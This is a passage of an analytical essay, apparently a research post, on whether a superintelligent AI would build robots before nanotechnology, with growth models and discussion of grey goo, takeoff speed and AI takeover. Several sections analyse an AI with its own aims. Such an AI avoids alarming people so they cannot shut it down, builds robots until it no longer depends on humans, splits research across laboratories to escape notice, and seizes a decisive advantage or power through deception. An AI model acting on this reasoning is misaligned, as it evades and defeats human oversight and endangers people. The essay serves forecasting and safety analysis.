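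With *T* at one year, a one-year research project is below the break-even point, so building robots first would delay it. For a ten-year project, the AI should build robots for 2.8 years and would finish the project in 4.2 years in total. A hundred-year project would take about 7.6 years, including 6.1 years of building. The table shows the shortest total time for other values of *T*.

| Doubling time (*T*) | Break-even point | 1 year of research | 10 years of research | 100 years of research |
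|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.7 years | just under 1 year | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 1 year | 1.4 years | 1 year (go direct) | 4.2 years | 7.6 years |
| 2 years | 2.9 years | 1 year (go direct) | 6.5 years | 13.1 years |
| 5 years | 7.2 years | 1 year (go direct) | 9.6 years | 26.2 years |

Astronomers worked out the same mathematics for a different purpose. In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked when a scientist should put off a long calculation and buy a faster computer later. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, waiting gives an earlier finish only for calculations that would take more than 26 months on today's computers. Someone with a 41-month calculation could take a year off, buy a new computer and finish three months sooner than by starting immediately. *Simulations* (2012), a paper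 on the pitfalls of computer modelling, gives the same rule but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. The projected growth of a robot economy is also an extrapolation, and no such economy exists yet.

Unlike the astronomers, who could wait while other people improved the computers, the AI would have to use its own resources to grow. The turnpike theorem in economics suggests that it should still build first. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder explains that a planner with a long enough horizon should invest in whatever makes the economy grow fastest, and redirect production to the final goal only at the end. This holds for almost any goal.

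The model counts against the "never" in premise 4. Above the break-even point, making the research ten times harder adds only 3.3 years when *T* is one year, because the robots multiply tenfold in those 3.3 years. A project that would take today's laboratories a thousand years could be finished in about eleven years.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, doubling capacity always halves the research time, but extra capacity doesn't help while researchers are waiting for cells to grow or for the results of the previous batch. If nine years of a ten-year project were spent waiting, more robots could shorten only the remaining year, which is below the break-even point, so the AI should start the research at once. If five of the ten years were spent waiting, building robots first would still help, but the project would take 8.2 years instead of the 4.2 it would take with no waiting.

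Extra capacity may also speed up parallel work less than the model assumes, because separate teams tend to repeat each other's experiments. If the AI needed four times the capacity to halve the research time, the break-even point would double to 2.9 years and the ten-year project would take 6.5 years.

The model also puts all of the robots' output back into growth. Davidson pointed out in the thread that people currently reinvest only about 20% of what they produce, and that if this continued, robots would multiply five times more slowly. Building robots first would then save only about five months on a ten-year project. Binder's sector-by-sector calculation gives a smaller slowdown. With factories running around the clock, energy output doubles in 2.4 years if consumption stays at today's level, and in just under six years if 80% of output goes to consumers.

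The constant doubling time is a more serious simplification, because today's economy isn't organised for building machines and would take years to reorganise. If factories keep their current hours, Binder finds that energy output first doubles after 4.3 years, doubles again by 6.2 years and a third time by 7.7. If research capacity grew at the same pace, a ten-year project would finish soonest, after 8.7 years in total, if it started once capacity had quadrupled. Building first would save time only if the research would otherwise take more than about eight years, or about five if the factories ran around the clock.

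But an AI could equip more laboratories long before the whole economy had doubled. Energy is the slowest part of the economy to grow, and adding laboratories doesn't require doubling the power supply. In the same calculation, machinery output doubles within months. With round-the-clock production, the number of robots passes 20 million in about four years.

A superintelligent AI might not need a larger economy to build nanotechnology. In an online discussion of Drexler's work, one participant guessed that human researchers could develop it for roughly $1 billion, if they spent the money thoughtfully. A significant part would go on experiments that had to run one after another, and the participant doubted that AI could speed up the work more than tenfold. If this is right, the world can already supply all the equipment the project needs, and robots couldn't shorten most of the delay.

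The AI could also do research while it built robots. Electron microscopes and chemists are of little use in a robot factory, so laboratory research could start on the first day. If it continued throughout the building phase, the ten-year project in the original model would take 3.8 years instead of 4.2. This saves little time, but the AI would learn from early experiments how large *A* is.

Nobody yet knows whether building robots first would be faster. Denain and Ho suggest estimating how long a given number of AI workers, with a given speed and equipment, would take to develop a precisely defined technology. For nanotechnology there are only guesses, which range from a few days for a superintelligence to titotal's 60 years or more for human researchers at the pace of 2023. The break-even point falls within that range on any of these assumptions.

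### Whether computing power would run short

The guess of a few days came from a commenter on Hadshar and Davidson's post, who suspected a superintelligence would need only one laboratory to start. In that case, it would want large robots only if they sped up the nanotechnology or it valued them for their own sake. If it couldn't get nanotechnology quickly, its strategy would depend on whether it was short of time, computing power or laboratory equipment.

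Another participant thought that computing power might run short. The AI needs chips to think and more chips to run simulations good enough to replace most of the experiments, but it can't get many more without expanding industry. Until then it would have to rely on hired people and clunky robots to supply the computers for the next stage. On this account, the robots would come first because they can build chip factories and power stations, even if they do no laboratory work.

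How much the extra computers would help depends on the problem. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, computing power had to grow exponentially for results to improve at a steady rate. If molecular simulation is similar, each doubling of the world's computers would improve results by only about as much as the previous doubling did.

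Physicists' methods for simulating electrons show how demanding this can be. With GW, the more accurate of the two approximations described earlier, computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons. Simulating a molecule twice as large in the same time therefore takes 16 times the computing power, or four doublings. An exact solution on the grid of ten points per direction would take about ten doublings for every additional electron. A robot economy that doubled every year would need about a decade to add one electron to the simulation, so a better method would help the AI far more than extra chips.

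Waiting for better chips would not help much either. Hadshar and Davidson wrote that the computing power of AI chips per dollar doubles about every two years, but a reader who looked at the best chips since 2008 put the doubling time at four to five years. At that slower pace, the astronomers' rule would favour waiting only if a simulation would take more than about six or seven years on today's chips. Chip production is also slow to expand, because engineers have to spend time adjusting a new factory before most of its chips work. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder counts this among the delays that robot labour can't eliminate, along with the time concrete takes to harden.

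The commenter who had suggested one laboratory and a few days replied that even crude nanotechnology would remove the shortage. The first molecular machines might work only in a vacuum or at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, waste energy, and need very pure supplies full of rare elements. But if they could make a wide range of precise designs within a day, and had copied themselves until they filled a beaker, the AI could use them to try about a billion different experiments at once and would hardly need simulations.

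The numbers are plausible once such machines exist. One machine becomes a billion after 30 doublings, which takes a month at one doubling a day. The AI would also have to give the machines different instructions and read the results. Biologists already do something similar for the narrow purpose of finding proteins that stick to a target. They mix billions of different proteins with the target, wash away those that don't stick, and read the DNA attached to the rest.

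But the example starts after the hardest step. The Ottawa company's equipment is similarly crude, but it can't copy itself. The commenter acknowledged that computing power could still run short before even crude nanotechnology existed, but thought this would happen only if the crude version were very hard to design. It may well be, since nobody has produced a complete design.

People in other discussions disagreed about which resource would run short. One expected a million superintelligences to have plenty of brilliant ideas, but couldn't decide whether experimental data or computing power for simulations would limit them more. Another objected that no laboratory was equipped for the relevant work without years of preparatory chemistry. The Ottawa experiments have weakened that objection, though it still holds against plans to finish in days. A shortage of data would call for more laboratories,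 which people could build and staff. Only a severe shortage of computing power would give the AI a strong reason to expand the whole economy first.

### Smaller machines and engineered organisms

The robots in these estimates are roughly human-sized, and smaller ones might multiply faster. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that most industrial processes run five times as fast at one-fifth scale, and estimated that a miniature economy could double in about five weeks. Its products would weigh 1/125 as much, but some of the small machines could build full-sized ones.

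With a doubling time of five weeks, the ten-year project in the model would take about nine months. The reader admitted that ovens, the spread of heat and electric motors don't follow the rule, and nobody has built such an economy. Still, the AI could get much of the benefit of small size without building at the scale of molecules.

One commenter proposed another middle route using engineered insects. It would start with 1,000 creatures the size of fruit flies, each weighing a milligram and carrying DNA designed by AI. Their number would double every two days, so after 100 days they would weigh a billion tonnes. They would then merge in groups of about 100 kg, and each group would turn into a single large body over a few weeks. These ten billion workers would then build ordinary mines, factories and power stations.

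The arithmetic is right, but the insects would run out of food. They would need to gain half a billion tonnes in the last two days, while farmers harvest only about 8 million tonnes of grain a day. A smaller plan for 100 million workers would take 86 days and use a large share of the world's grain near the end. Those 100 million workers would still be several times the number of humanoids that Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could plausibly make in a year by the end of 2030.

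It is much less clear whether an AI could design such creatures. The participant who called the idea silly thought that by the time an AI understood biology well enough, nobody would need to ask about an industrial explosion. The proposer replied that fast and accurate simulators of chemistry and biology might be enough, even for AIs near the human level, with enough time and computing power. The critic answered that nobody could build such simulators without already understanding biology that well. Even with them, the AI would have to search an enormous number of possible designs for something that might not exist.

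The proposer's best argument was that animals already walk, lift and dig with bodies made of cells, so some of the objections to Drexler's machines don't apply. But this shows only that the finished workers are possible, not that millions of separate insects could turn into one.

Davidson asked whether anything in nature does this. He noted that metamorphosis changes a single organism as it grows. Social amoebae come closer. When food runs out, thousands of separate cells gather into a slug that crawls away. But the slug is only a few millimetres long, and its cells don't have to dismantle legs, wings and brains first. Davidson also pointed out that larger and more sophisticated animals generally take longer to reproduce. He doubted that the workers could adapt to whatever the economy needed, because their DNA might not have room for all the necessary behaviour and they might not be able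 to learn to follow an AI's instructions.

Keeping control of the insects over 50 doublings would be difficult too. Another reader of the post, discussing fast-growing organisms in general, noted that an organism uses energy to make substances on demand, so mutants that stopped making them would grow faster and take over. If the designers prevented the organism from evolving, its predators and parasites would still evolve and hold its numbers down. An AI could avoid some of these problems by growing the insects in sealed tanks, but someone would have to build the tanks first.

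In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives another reason why fast-growing organisms couldn't replace industry. Even the fastest-growing algae can't generate electricity, hold a stable large shape or move energy over long distances, so he writes that nothing like them could power a real economy. But engineered organisms could be useful to an AI well before they could do any of that, for example by making proteins for its experiments. That would take ordinary fermentation tanks and technicians, not ten billion workers.

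Whether this route contradicts the forecast that robots come first depends partly on what counts as nanotechnology. If engineered cells count, as Davidson agreed they should, nanotechnology would come first and then produce the large workers. If only Drexler's machines count, those workers would be biological robots that came before nanotechnology.

### Robots that companies have already built

The AI might not have to build its first robots. The commenter who compared robots to cars and drones thought a human-level AI could start driving Tesla's whole fleet at once. If companies sell general-purpose robots the way Tesla sells cars, a superintelligence could have millions of existing robots to run. Binder similarly expects companies to have automated much of the economy by the time AI can do all human work, which would shorten the slow early years of growth.

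In the model, the direct route becomes more attractive if robots built for other purposes can also do research. Suppose robots bought for warehouses and car plants could also staff laboratories and raised research capacity eightfold. A ten-year project would then take 15 months, which is below the break-even point of about 17 months, so the AI would do better to start its research immediately than to build more robots first. Robots would still have come before nanotechnology and made it arrive sooner, even though the AI never chose to build them.

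The robots might also be few enough that people still did most of the world's physical work, in which case there would have been no robot phase. Many of them, such as drones and robot vacuum cleaners, couldn't prepare a sample or repair a vacuum pump, even if there were millions of them. Better robots also wouldn't shorten the wait if the AI needed cells to grow.

The participant who expected a superintelligence to make workable robots out of old machinery thought they could even be a better choice than hired people. People need practice to get good at a physical task, and a superintelligence would keep changing its methods, so its workers would always be beginners. But software could learn to control the old machines in a simulation within minutes. This may be optimistic about simulation, since training in it has so far worked poorly for delicate handling. Laboratory technicians, at least,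 also already have much of the practice they need.

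## Why a superintelligence might think nanotechnology too dangerous

A superintelligence that knew how to build nanotechnology quickly might still decide doing so was too dangerous. The commenter assumed that such an AI would never build it, which follows only if the danger is permanent. Whether the danger is permanent depends partly on who is in danger.

An AI with aims of its own would worry about its survival and its plans. It might lose control of machines that copy themselves. A failed attempt might alarm people while it still needed them to run its power stations, and rivals might copy its designs. An AI that served humans would worry about accidents and about what people would do with the technology. It might also have orders not to build nanotechnology, however dangerous or safe it thought the technology was.

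How an AI judged an accident with nanotechnology would depend on its aims and on whether it needed people. Suppose runaway nanomachines destroyed much of the world's farmland. An AI that served humans would consider this a catastrophe. An AI with other aims might object only because it needed the people who would starve. If it could maintain itself without people, it might not object at all, provided its own equipment was safe.

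### Grey goo

The best-known danger is an accident of this kind. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler warned that artificial bacteria might be tougher than natural ones, spread on the wind like pollen and destroy all life on Earth within days. He thought a simple laboratory accident could start the process. People came to call this "grey goo", a name meant as a reminder that machines able to wipe out life might be uninteresting in themselves.

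Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, made a first attempt to calculate how fast this could happen. He focused mainly on machines that would use living things as both raw material and fuel, since ordinary rock contains too little energy to run them. He found that heat would limit how fast they could multiply. Making a kilogram of such machines would release about 100 million joules. The Earth can shed extra heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only when it is warmer, so the faster the machines multiplied, the hotter the planet would get.

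Freitas estimated that machines that warmed the Earth by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume all living matter. They would give off roughly a thousand times as much power as humanity used in 2000, so satellites could detect them long before they finished. Machines that multiplied slowly enough for their heat to go undetected would take many years. They would also have to outpace the regrowth of plants, which he thought would mean removing between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter every year.

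The 20-month figure depends on how much heat the machines release. Drexler calculated that molecular manufacturing might in theory release a thousand times less heat per kilogram, in which case the heat would give much less warning. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and he thought the first machines would be wasteful.

He also thought grey goo was highly unlikely to start by accident. A machine that could live on any kind of organic matter would be very difficult to design, and somebody would have to work on it deliberately for a long time. Drexler's designs also contain much more sulphur than living things do, so collecting enough of it could make copying up to about 40 times slower. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* similarly describes grey goo as "now considered unlikely, but still possible".

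Freitas was less convincing about how to stop an outbreak. He proposed that defenders build many tiny machines of their own in advance to look for intruders. In the May 2000 message *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Yudkowsky endorsed the programmer Hal Finney's objection that a system able to check every cell on the planet would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, while the machines it was meant to stop were less efficient than green plants. Somebody could therefore probably build the threat long before anybody could build the defence.

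A superintelligence might design both more quickly, but it would still need a great deal of manufacturing capacity to deploy the defence. Until it had that capacity, it would have a good reason not to release anything that could live and multiply outdoors.

### Factories that stay where they are

A superintelligence could still build nanotechnology that stays indoors. In their 2004 paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient without self-replicating machines, as Drexler (2004) explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'*.

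A free-living replicator has to find its food, break it down, get energy from it and carry instructions for building every one of its parts. A factory has none of these problems if its owner supplies purified chemicals and electricity. Each machine inside can do a single job, such as moving a molecule from one place to another. A machine that came loose couldn't copy itself, because it would have no instructions for doing so and no supply of chemicals or electricity. If the whole factory malfunctioned, the owner could cut off the supplies.

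Fixed factories could still multiply. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology suggests a tabletop factory might build a copy of itself in an hour. At that rate, one factory could become about a thousand in ten hours. But somebody would have to connect each new one to power, chemicals and cooling, so the owner could stop the growth after any doubling.

A fixed factory removes most of the danger of grey goo but not of misuse, since a factory that can build almost anything can also build weapons. Drexler complained that talk of grey goo had distracted people from more serious issues, including strategic competition. An AI with a fixed factory would worry less about accidents and more about who controlled the factory and its designs.

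A fixed factory would also leave the AI dependent on the people who supplied its electricity and chemicals, until it had robots or other machines to replace them.

### Whether replicators could evolve

Some replicators might be safe when their designer released them but become dangerous later. If a machine copied its instructions imperfectly, and the altered copy multiplied faster than the original, the copy's descendants would eventually outnumber the original's. They might no longer do what they were designed to do, or might stop responding to a shutdown signal.

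Digital error-checking could make this extremely unlikely. Suppose each machine stores its instructions as a string of ones and zeros, followed by a 64-bit check number calculated from them. Before a machine uses a copy, it recalculates the check number and destroys the copy if the numbers don't match. A randomly altered copy would have about one chance in 18 billion billion of passing.

A gram of the smallest replicators that Freitas considered plausible would contain about 600 trillion machines. Even if every copy had an error, there would be only about one chance in 30,000 that any error went undetected. A million tonnes would contain a trillion times as many machines, and about 30 million errors would go undetected. Doubling the length of the check number would add only eight bytes to each machine's instructions and would cut the expected number of undetected errors in the million tonnes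 to about two trillionths.

The check protects the instructions but not the machinery that reads them. Radiation might break the checker, for example. The machine's offspring would normally still be sound, because the machine would build them from instructions that described a working checker. Evolution could begin only if the machine also miscopied its instructions in a way that left out the checker and kept everything else working. A designer could make this even rarer by including several independent checkers.

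This assumes that the machines are otherwise reliable. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology expects fewer than one failure in a quadrillion operations, whereas the best result from the Ottawa experiments was 100 successes in a row. Error-checking wouldn't catch a mistake in the original design, because every machine would copy it perfectly. It also wouldn't stop people from altering the instructions on purpose, since they could calculate a new check number.

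Engineered cells are harder to protect from mutation. They also correct errors when they copy their DNA, but some errors get through, and many altered cells survive and reproduce. Biologists can make a cell depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist outdoors, or give it genes that kill it if it escapes, but mutations can disable these safeguards. Several safeguards together would be more reliable, because a cell would have to lose all of them to survive outdoors. A superintelligence could also keep the cells in sealed tanks, or make proteins without living cells, as OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks did.

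Drexler's machines would therefore be much easier to keep from evolving, but nobody can build them yet. An AI that started with today's biotechnology would have to rely more on containment.

### Misuse and instructions to refrain

Better engineering would do little to prevent misuse. Once people knew how to build a general-purpose molecular factory, nobody could make them forget it. An AI that served humans might keep the design secret and operate the only factory itself, but people would still learn from its products that such a factory was possible. The AI might conclude that humanity would be better off without the technology.

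People have made similar arguments about human researchers. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed that humanity "relinquish" emerging biological, information and nanotechnologies (Hughes, 2007, *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*). The campaign organisation ETC Group later called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research because of safety concerns.

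In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle argue that blocking the research would make the world more dangerous. They expect that somebody would carry on anyway, so a ban would mostly hold back responsible groups and delay the defences they could have built.

This argument is reasonable for a world with many competing laboratories. It is weaker if a single superintelligence is far ahead of everyone else, because it might be able to detect and stop forbidden research. If there are several superintelligences, an order that binds only one would leave the others free to continue, and the AI that obeyed might then be unable to protect the people who gave the order.

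Those people might also give a narrower order. Freitas wanted an immediate international moratorium, but only on experiments with non-biological machines that forage and multiply on their own. Researchers could still simulate them. He also pointed to safer ways of replicating, such as the "broadcast architecture", in which the machines receive their instructions from outside and can't work without them. An AI that followed these rules could still build fixed factories.

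A ban on all nanotechnology would fit premise 4 better, but people might lift it after years of successful tests, or because a rival country was about to finish its own factory. To predict that an obedient AI would never build nanotechnology, the commenter would have to predict that nobody with authority over it would ever lift the ban.

### Which dangers would last

Premise 4 treats a judgement of "too dangerous" as final, but several of these dangers could shrink while the AI waited.

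| Danger | What might reduce it | Whether waiting would help |
|---|---|---|
| Replicators get out of control | Tests, error-checking or fixed factories | Yes, if the AI uses the time for testing |
| A failed attempt alarms people the AI depends on | Robots that can do those people's work | Yes, once there are enough robots |
| Rivals copy the technology | A long lead or an agreement | Usually not, because rivals may catch up |
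| People misuse the technology | Secrecy, monitoring and defences | Only if the defences are ready first |
| The AI has orders to refrain | New orders | Only if people change their minds |

An AI with aims of its own might worry most about alarming people too soon. If its first molecular machines failed in public, people might shut it down, and it couldn't resist while it relied on tens of millions of them for electricity and chips. It might be safer for the AI to build robots until it no longer needed those people, and only then start on nanotechnology, even if nanotechnology was the easier project. The robot phase would then lead to nanotechnology, which the commenter said could never happen.

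### Waiting or acting now

Waiting has risks too. People might discover what the AI was planning and stop it, or a rival might build nanotechnology first. The following comparison is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the AI fails if it acts now, and *q* the smaller chance that it fails after waiting. Let *d* be the chance that somebody stops or overtakes it in the meantime. Then

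chance of success if it acts now = 1 − *p*

chance of success if it waits = (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*).

Suppose *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.05. Acting now succeeds 80% of the time. If *d* is 0.1, waiting succeeds 85.5% of the time and is the better choice. If *d* is 0.2, waiting succeeds only 76% of the time, so the AI should act now. In general, waiting is better when

*d* < (*p* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*),

which here is about 16%.

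How long the AI can wait depends on how quickly this risk builds up. If somebody had a 5% chance of stopping or overtaking it each year, it could wait a little over three years before the risk outweighed the benefit. At 10% a year, it could wait only about 20 months. In the earlier model, an AI facing a ten-year research project did best to spend 2.8 years building robots first. If the only benefit of those robots was greater safety, building them would be worth the risk at 5% a year but not at 10%.

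The AI might also be able to reduce *p* without waiting long. It could start with a fixed factory instead of free-living replicators, or test one part at a time in a sealed chamber. So it might reject the most dangerous kind of nanotechnology and begin work on a safer kind the same day.

The comparison leaves out the option of never building nanotechnology. With a 20% chance of failure, the AI would choose that option only if failure was more than four times as bad as success was good. If testing reduced the chance to 5%, failure would have to be more than 19 times as bad. An AI that served humans might think failure was that bad if it could cause human extinction. But it would also have to believe that further testing couldn't make the risk acceptable, and that nobody else would build the technology if it didn't.

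### Competition between AIs

Each additional rival makes waiting riskier. Suppose each one has an independent 5% chance of finishing first while the AI waits. With three rivals, *d* is about 14%, and the AI in the example should still wait. With four, *d* is about 19%, and the AI should act now.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI with a lead of only a few months in fast-replicating nanotechnology could plausibly destroy all its competitors, human or AI. If they are right, several AIs might all rush to avoid finishing second, even though each would prefer that they all wait.

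Two AIs that served the same people might not care which of them finished first. An AI that was two years ahead of its nearest rival could test for a year and still finish first. Competing AIs might also agree to wait, but each would need a way to check that the others were complying. Freitas's satellites could detect a large population of hot replicators outdoors, but they would be much less likely to notice a tabletop factory in an ordinary laboratory.

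### Whether robots would be safer

Robots have some of the same risks. A rival could copy their designs or take control of their software, and an army could use them as weapons. But a runaway robot economy is much less worrying. If robots take about a year to double in number and need mines, factories and power stations to do it, their owners would have plenty of time to notice a problem and shut the factories down.

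It is harder to predict whether robots would alarm people. Companies already sell them, so a new robot factory might seem normal. But tens of millions of robots controlled by one AI would be impossible to hide, and people might object once they realised that the AI would soon be able to do without humans. An AI that feared this reaction might prefer a single hidden nanofactory to a large robot workforce, even if the nanofactory was more likely to fail. Or it might let companies build and own the robots for their own reasons, and take control only when it was ready to use them.

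## What the answer means for takeoff and for preparation

Whether an AI builds robots first affects how quickly the physical world would change, how much warning people would get and which precautions would help. The table compares the direct route, a robot phase and a biology-only world. In the biology-only world, nobody can make anything much more capable than engineered cells, so large machines have to do whatever the cells can't. A leader with a decisive advantage could defeat or take over every rival.

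| | Direct route | Robot phase first | Biology-only world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the physical transformation | Unknown time for research, then perhaps months | Years of growth in robots, then perhaps months | Probably a decade or more |
| What outsiders could see | Laboratory orders, and little else until late | Factories, robots, mines and power stations | Much the same as in a robot phase |
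| When AI could do without people | Once the builder can make chips and power equipment | Once robots can run the supply chain | Once robots can run the supply chain |
| Decisive advantage from production | Likely, even with a lead of months | Only with a lead of years | Only with a lead of years |

### How much time people would have

The direct route might not be quicker overall, because nobody knows how long the research would take. But most of the physical change would come at the end. Suppose the research takes five years and produces machines whose total mass doubles every week. Growing from one gram to a billion tonnes takes 50 doublings, or about a year, so the whole process takes about six years. Twenty weeks before the end, the machines weigh only about a thousand tonnes and would still fit in a warehouse.

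Robots would give people longer to react. Even if the doublings got shorter and the acceleration took only 2 to 10 years, the factories would be visible throughout.

Even without nanotechnology, the transformation could be enormous. Binder writes in *The AI industrial explosion part 2* that the economy could be many times its present size within a decade of full automation, even if technology stood still. A robot economy that doubled its energy use every year could run into a heat limit in about ten years, when it would be using about a thousand times as much energy as at the start. Freitas associated roughly that much extra heat with 4°C of warming, though solar panels would add less because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway.

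### What outsiders could see

If nanotechnology research costs about $1 billion, as one participant guessed, the work would be easy to miss in a world that spends more than $2 trillion a year on research. An AI could divide it among hundreds of laboratories, so that each supplier saw only a few unusual orders. Heavy use of simulations would raise a data centre's electricity bill, but the increase would be hard to distinguish from the effect of an AI company's other computing.

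Robots are easier to count. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every ten months. This growth doesn't show that robots are close to replacing the people who build them. A better sign would be a steady fall in the hours of human work that go into each new robot, including work on its parts. It would also help to know how long robots run between repairs.

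On the direct route, the earliest public warning might be AI hacking. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicts that AI will frighten people with hacking before bioterrorism. An AI that could break into most computers could steal money, chips and laboratory data to help it develop nanotechnology. But such attacks would not show what it could build with them.

### When an AI could do without people

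With a working molecular builder, an AI would still depend on the tens of millions of people in Cotra's estimate until it had its own supply of chips, power equipment and spare parts. A builder as general as the one Drexler described might provide these within weeks, but one that made only proteins would be much less useful.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes predicts that some AI will be able to survive indefinitely without humans almost as soon as human-level AI exists. He thinks it could do so without nanotechnology or a large robot workforce. He guesses that such an AI would need only about one gaming chip to think at human speed, and that the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies.

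In an online exchange, Byrnes gave an extreme example. Everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving a single AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, with one chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. When one robot breaks, the other repairs it. The AIs would take a long time to learn to make chips, but they would be in no hurry. Byrnes suggests they draw the circuits with electron beams, which is very slow but needs much simpler machines than today's factories use. The AIs could make up for the slowness by filling huge warehouses with the machines.

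His opponent replied that power grids would fail within days without people to run them, and that the rest of industry would fail within weeks or months. The opponent guessed that if AIs hadn't automated the economy beforehand, they would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots.

An AI with its own solar panels could keep running after the grid failed, so much depends on how many panels its computing requires. A gaming chip uses about 400 watts. A typical panel averages perhaps 80 watts over 24 hours, so five panels and a battery would be enough to run one chip. A superintelligence that needed 100,000 data-centre chips at 700 watts each would need almost 900,000 panels, not counting the power for cooling. Two robots couldn't collect and connect that many before many of the machines around them broke down.

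Repairs are the weaker part of Byrnes's example. If Lee is right that a prototype humanoid breaks down after a few days, two robots could easily fail at the same time, and the AI would have no way to fix either. Byrnes argues well that an AI wouldn't need nanotechnology to survive, but his AI does need robots, even if only a few at first.

### Whether the leader could take over

A lead matters more when machines multiply faster. If the leader starts *L* years before its rival and both double their machines every *T* years, the leader has

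2^(*L*/*T*)

times as many machines as the rival. With robots that double every year, a lead of three months gives the leader only 19% more. With nanomachines that double every week, the same lead gives it about 8,000 times as many. Real leads may be shorter than three months. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review by one member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to treating one AI company as three months or more ahead of the rest. But even a two-month lead would give the leader about 400 times as many nanomachines.

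This calculation assumes that the rival can't copy the technology or defend itself in the meantime. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questions that kind of assumption in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He complains that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about where they were. The scenario also expects cures for cancer and ageing, and mind uploading, by 2029, and he argues that a world with such technology should be harder to attack. His argument is strong for a robot phase, which would give other countries years to improve their defences. It is weaker for the direct route if the leader keeps its discoveries secret until it has enough machines to use them.

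The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took a similar view in 2022, holding that before any AI could win with nanotechnology, earlier AIs would have changed the world in more ordinary ways. They might have greatly accelerated human research, for instance, so the stronger AI would face a much better-equipped world. *Foom & Doom 1* describes this gradual picture as one in which world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Binder's four-year first doubling of energy production fits this pattern. If AI-run factories are spreading and growth is still this slow, people have some evidence that they are in a gradual takeoff.

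Byrnes doubts that gradual progress would help much. He borrows the term "free energy" for opportunities that nobody has used yet, such as unprotected chips or people who are easy to manipulate. Christiano hoped that well-behaved AIs would use up these opportunities before a dangerous one came along. Byrnes answers that a much smarter AI would find new opportunities that the earlier AIs couldn't see. Even if AI advanced in five steps, he thinks at least one step would be large enough for the newest AI to overpower everything that came before it.

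He expects the largest step because he thinks superintelligence will come from a new kind of AI, which could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligent in two years or less. He estimates that probably more than 95% of people who work on AI safety and governance instead expect progress to continue smoothly from today's language models. Christiano's argument is much stronger if they are right.

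Either way, nanotechnology may not decide the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their case for human extinction doesn't depend on it. Byrnes agrees that a superintelligence would be dangerous even without exotic nanotechnology. He says it could use payment or deception to get people to prevent rival AIs and start pandemics, although he notes that viruses are arguably a kind of nanotechnology.

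Byrnes's opponent accepted that an AI could eventually take over, but thought that many predictions of disaster assume, without saying so, that logistics would be easy for it. Logistics matter most in war, where an army needs a constant supply of fuel and parts. An AI without nanotechnology would have to get its machines through ordinary supply chains, and people who caught it trying to seize power could cut them off. Byrnes replied that Stalin became dictator of the Soviet Union with only human intelligence. The opponent pointed out that Stalin already held a powerful office and spent a long time making and breaking alliances. The example suggests that an AI could take over through people alone, but might take long enough for somebody to notice.

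### The dispute over the ending of *AI 2027*

Several readers thought the robot economy was the least believable part of *AI 2027*. One critic complained that the ending wasn't science-fictional enough, and that its special economic zones and robot factories seemed designed to look respectable. They expected AIs to make their replicators as small as possible. Even someone who rules out nanotechnology and synthetic biology should assume the AI would use the smallest replicator still possible, which probably wouldn't be a conventional factory. Ruling them out also means claiming that millions of superintelligences, each thinking tens or hundreds of times as fast as a person, would make no progress on either for years or decades.

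The critic also argued that robots capable of running factories could run biology laboratories, which would speed up biotechnology and then nanotechnology. This is a good reason to expect a short robot phase, but robots still come first in this scenario.

Another reader pointed out that *AI 2027* does discuss faster replicators, in a section that is collapsed by default. It imagines an indigestible alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. Engineered predators eat the alga and turn it into useful products, which supply floating factories that build rockets and more floating factories. *AI 2027* says such things are hard to reason about, and compares the attempt to a caveman wading into the sea and wondering how deep it gets.

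Starting from a single cell a hundredth of a millimetre across, algae that doubled twice a day would cover the oceans after about 82 doublings, or 41 days. But they would have to keep growing at full speed everywhere, even where iron is scarce.

The critic accepted the correction but still objected that the main story leaves such replicators out. Another participant thought leaving them out was sensible, because a scenario that didn't try to convince people who consider nanotechnology impossible would have little influence outside a small circle.

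A co-author of *AI 2027*, apparently Thomas Larsen, agreed with the critic. He had argued at the time for a much crazier ending, with a far larger role for nanotechnology and superhuman persuasion, and he still thinks it was a mistake not to write one. MIRI's reviewer also couldn't see why nanobots take so long in the scenario, and expected crude nanotechnology to arrive sooner. The reviewer wondered whether a superintelligence would need special zones at all, since it might persuade people to let it build wherever it wanted.

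These objections make *AI 2027* weaker evidence that a superintelligence would need robots, because at least one co-author never favoured that ending. But they don't show that nanotechnology would be quick to develop, since neither the co-author nor MIRI's reviewer estimated how long the research would take.

### What *AI 2040* assumes about robots

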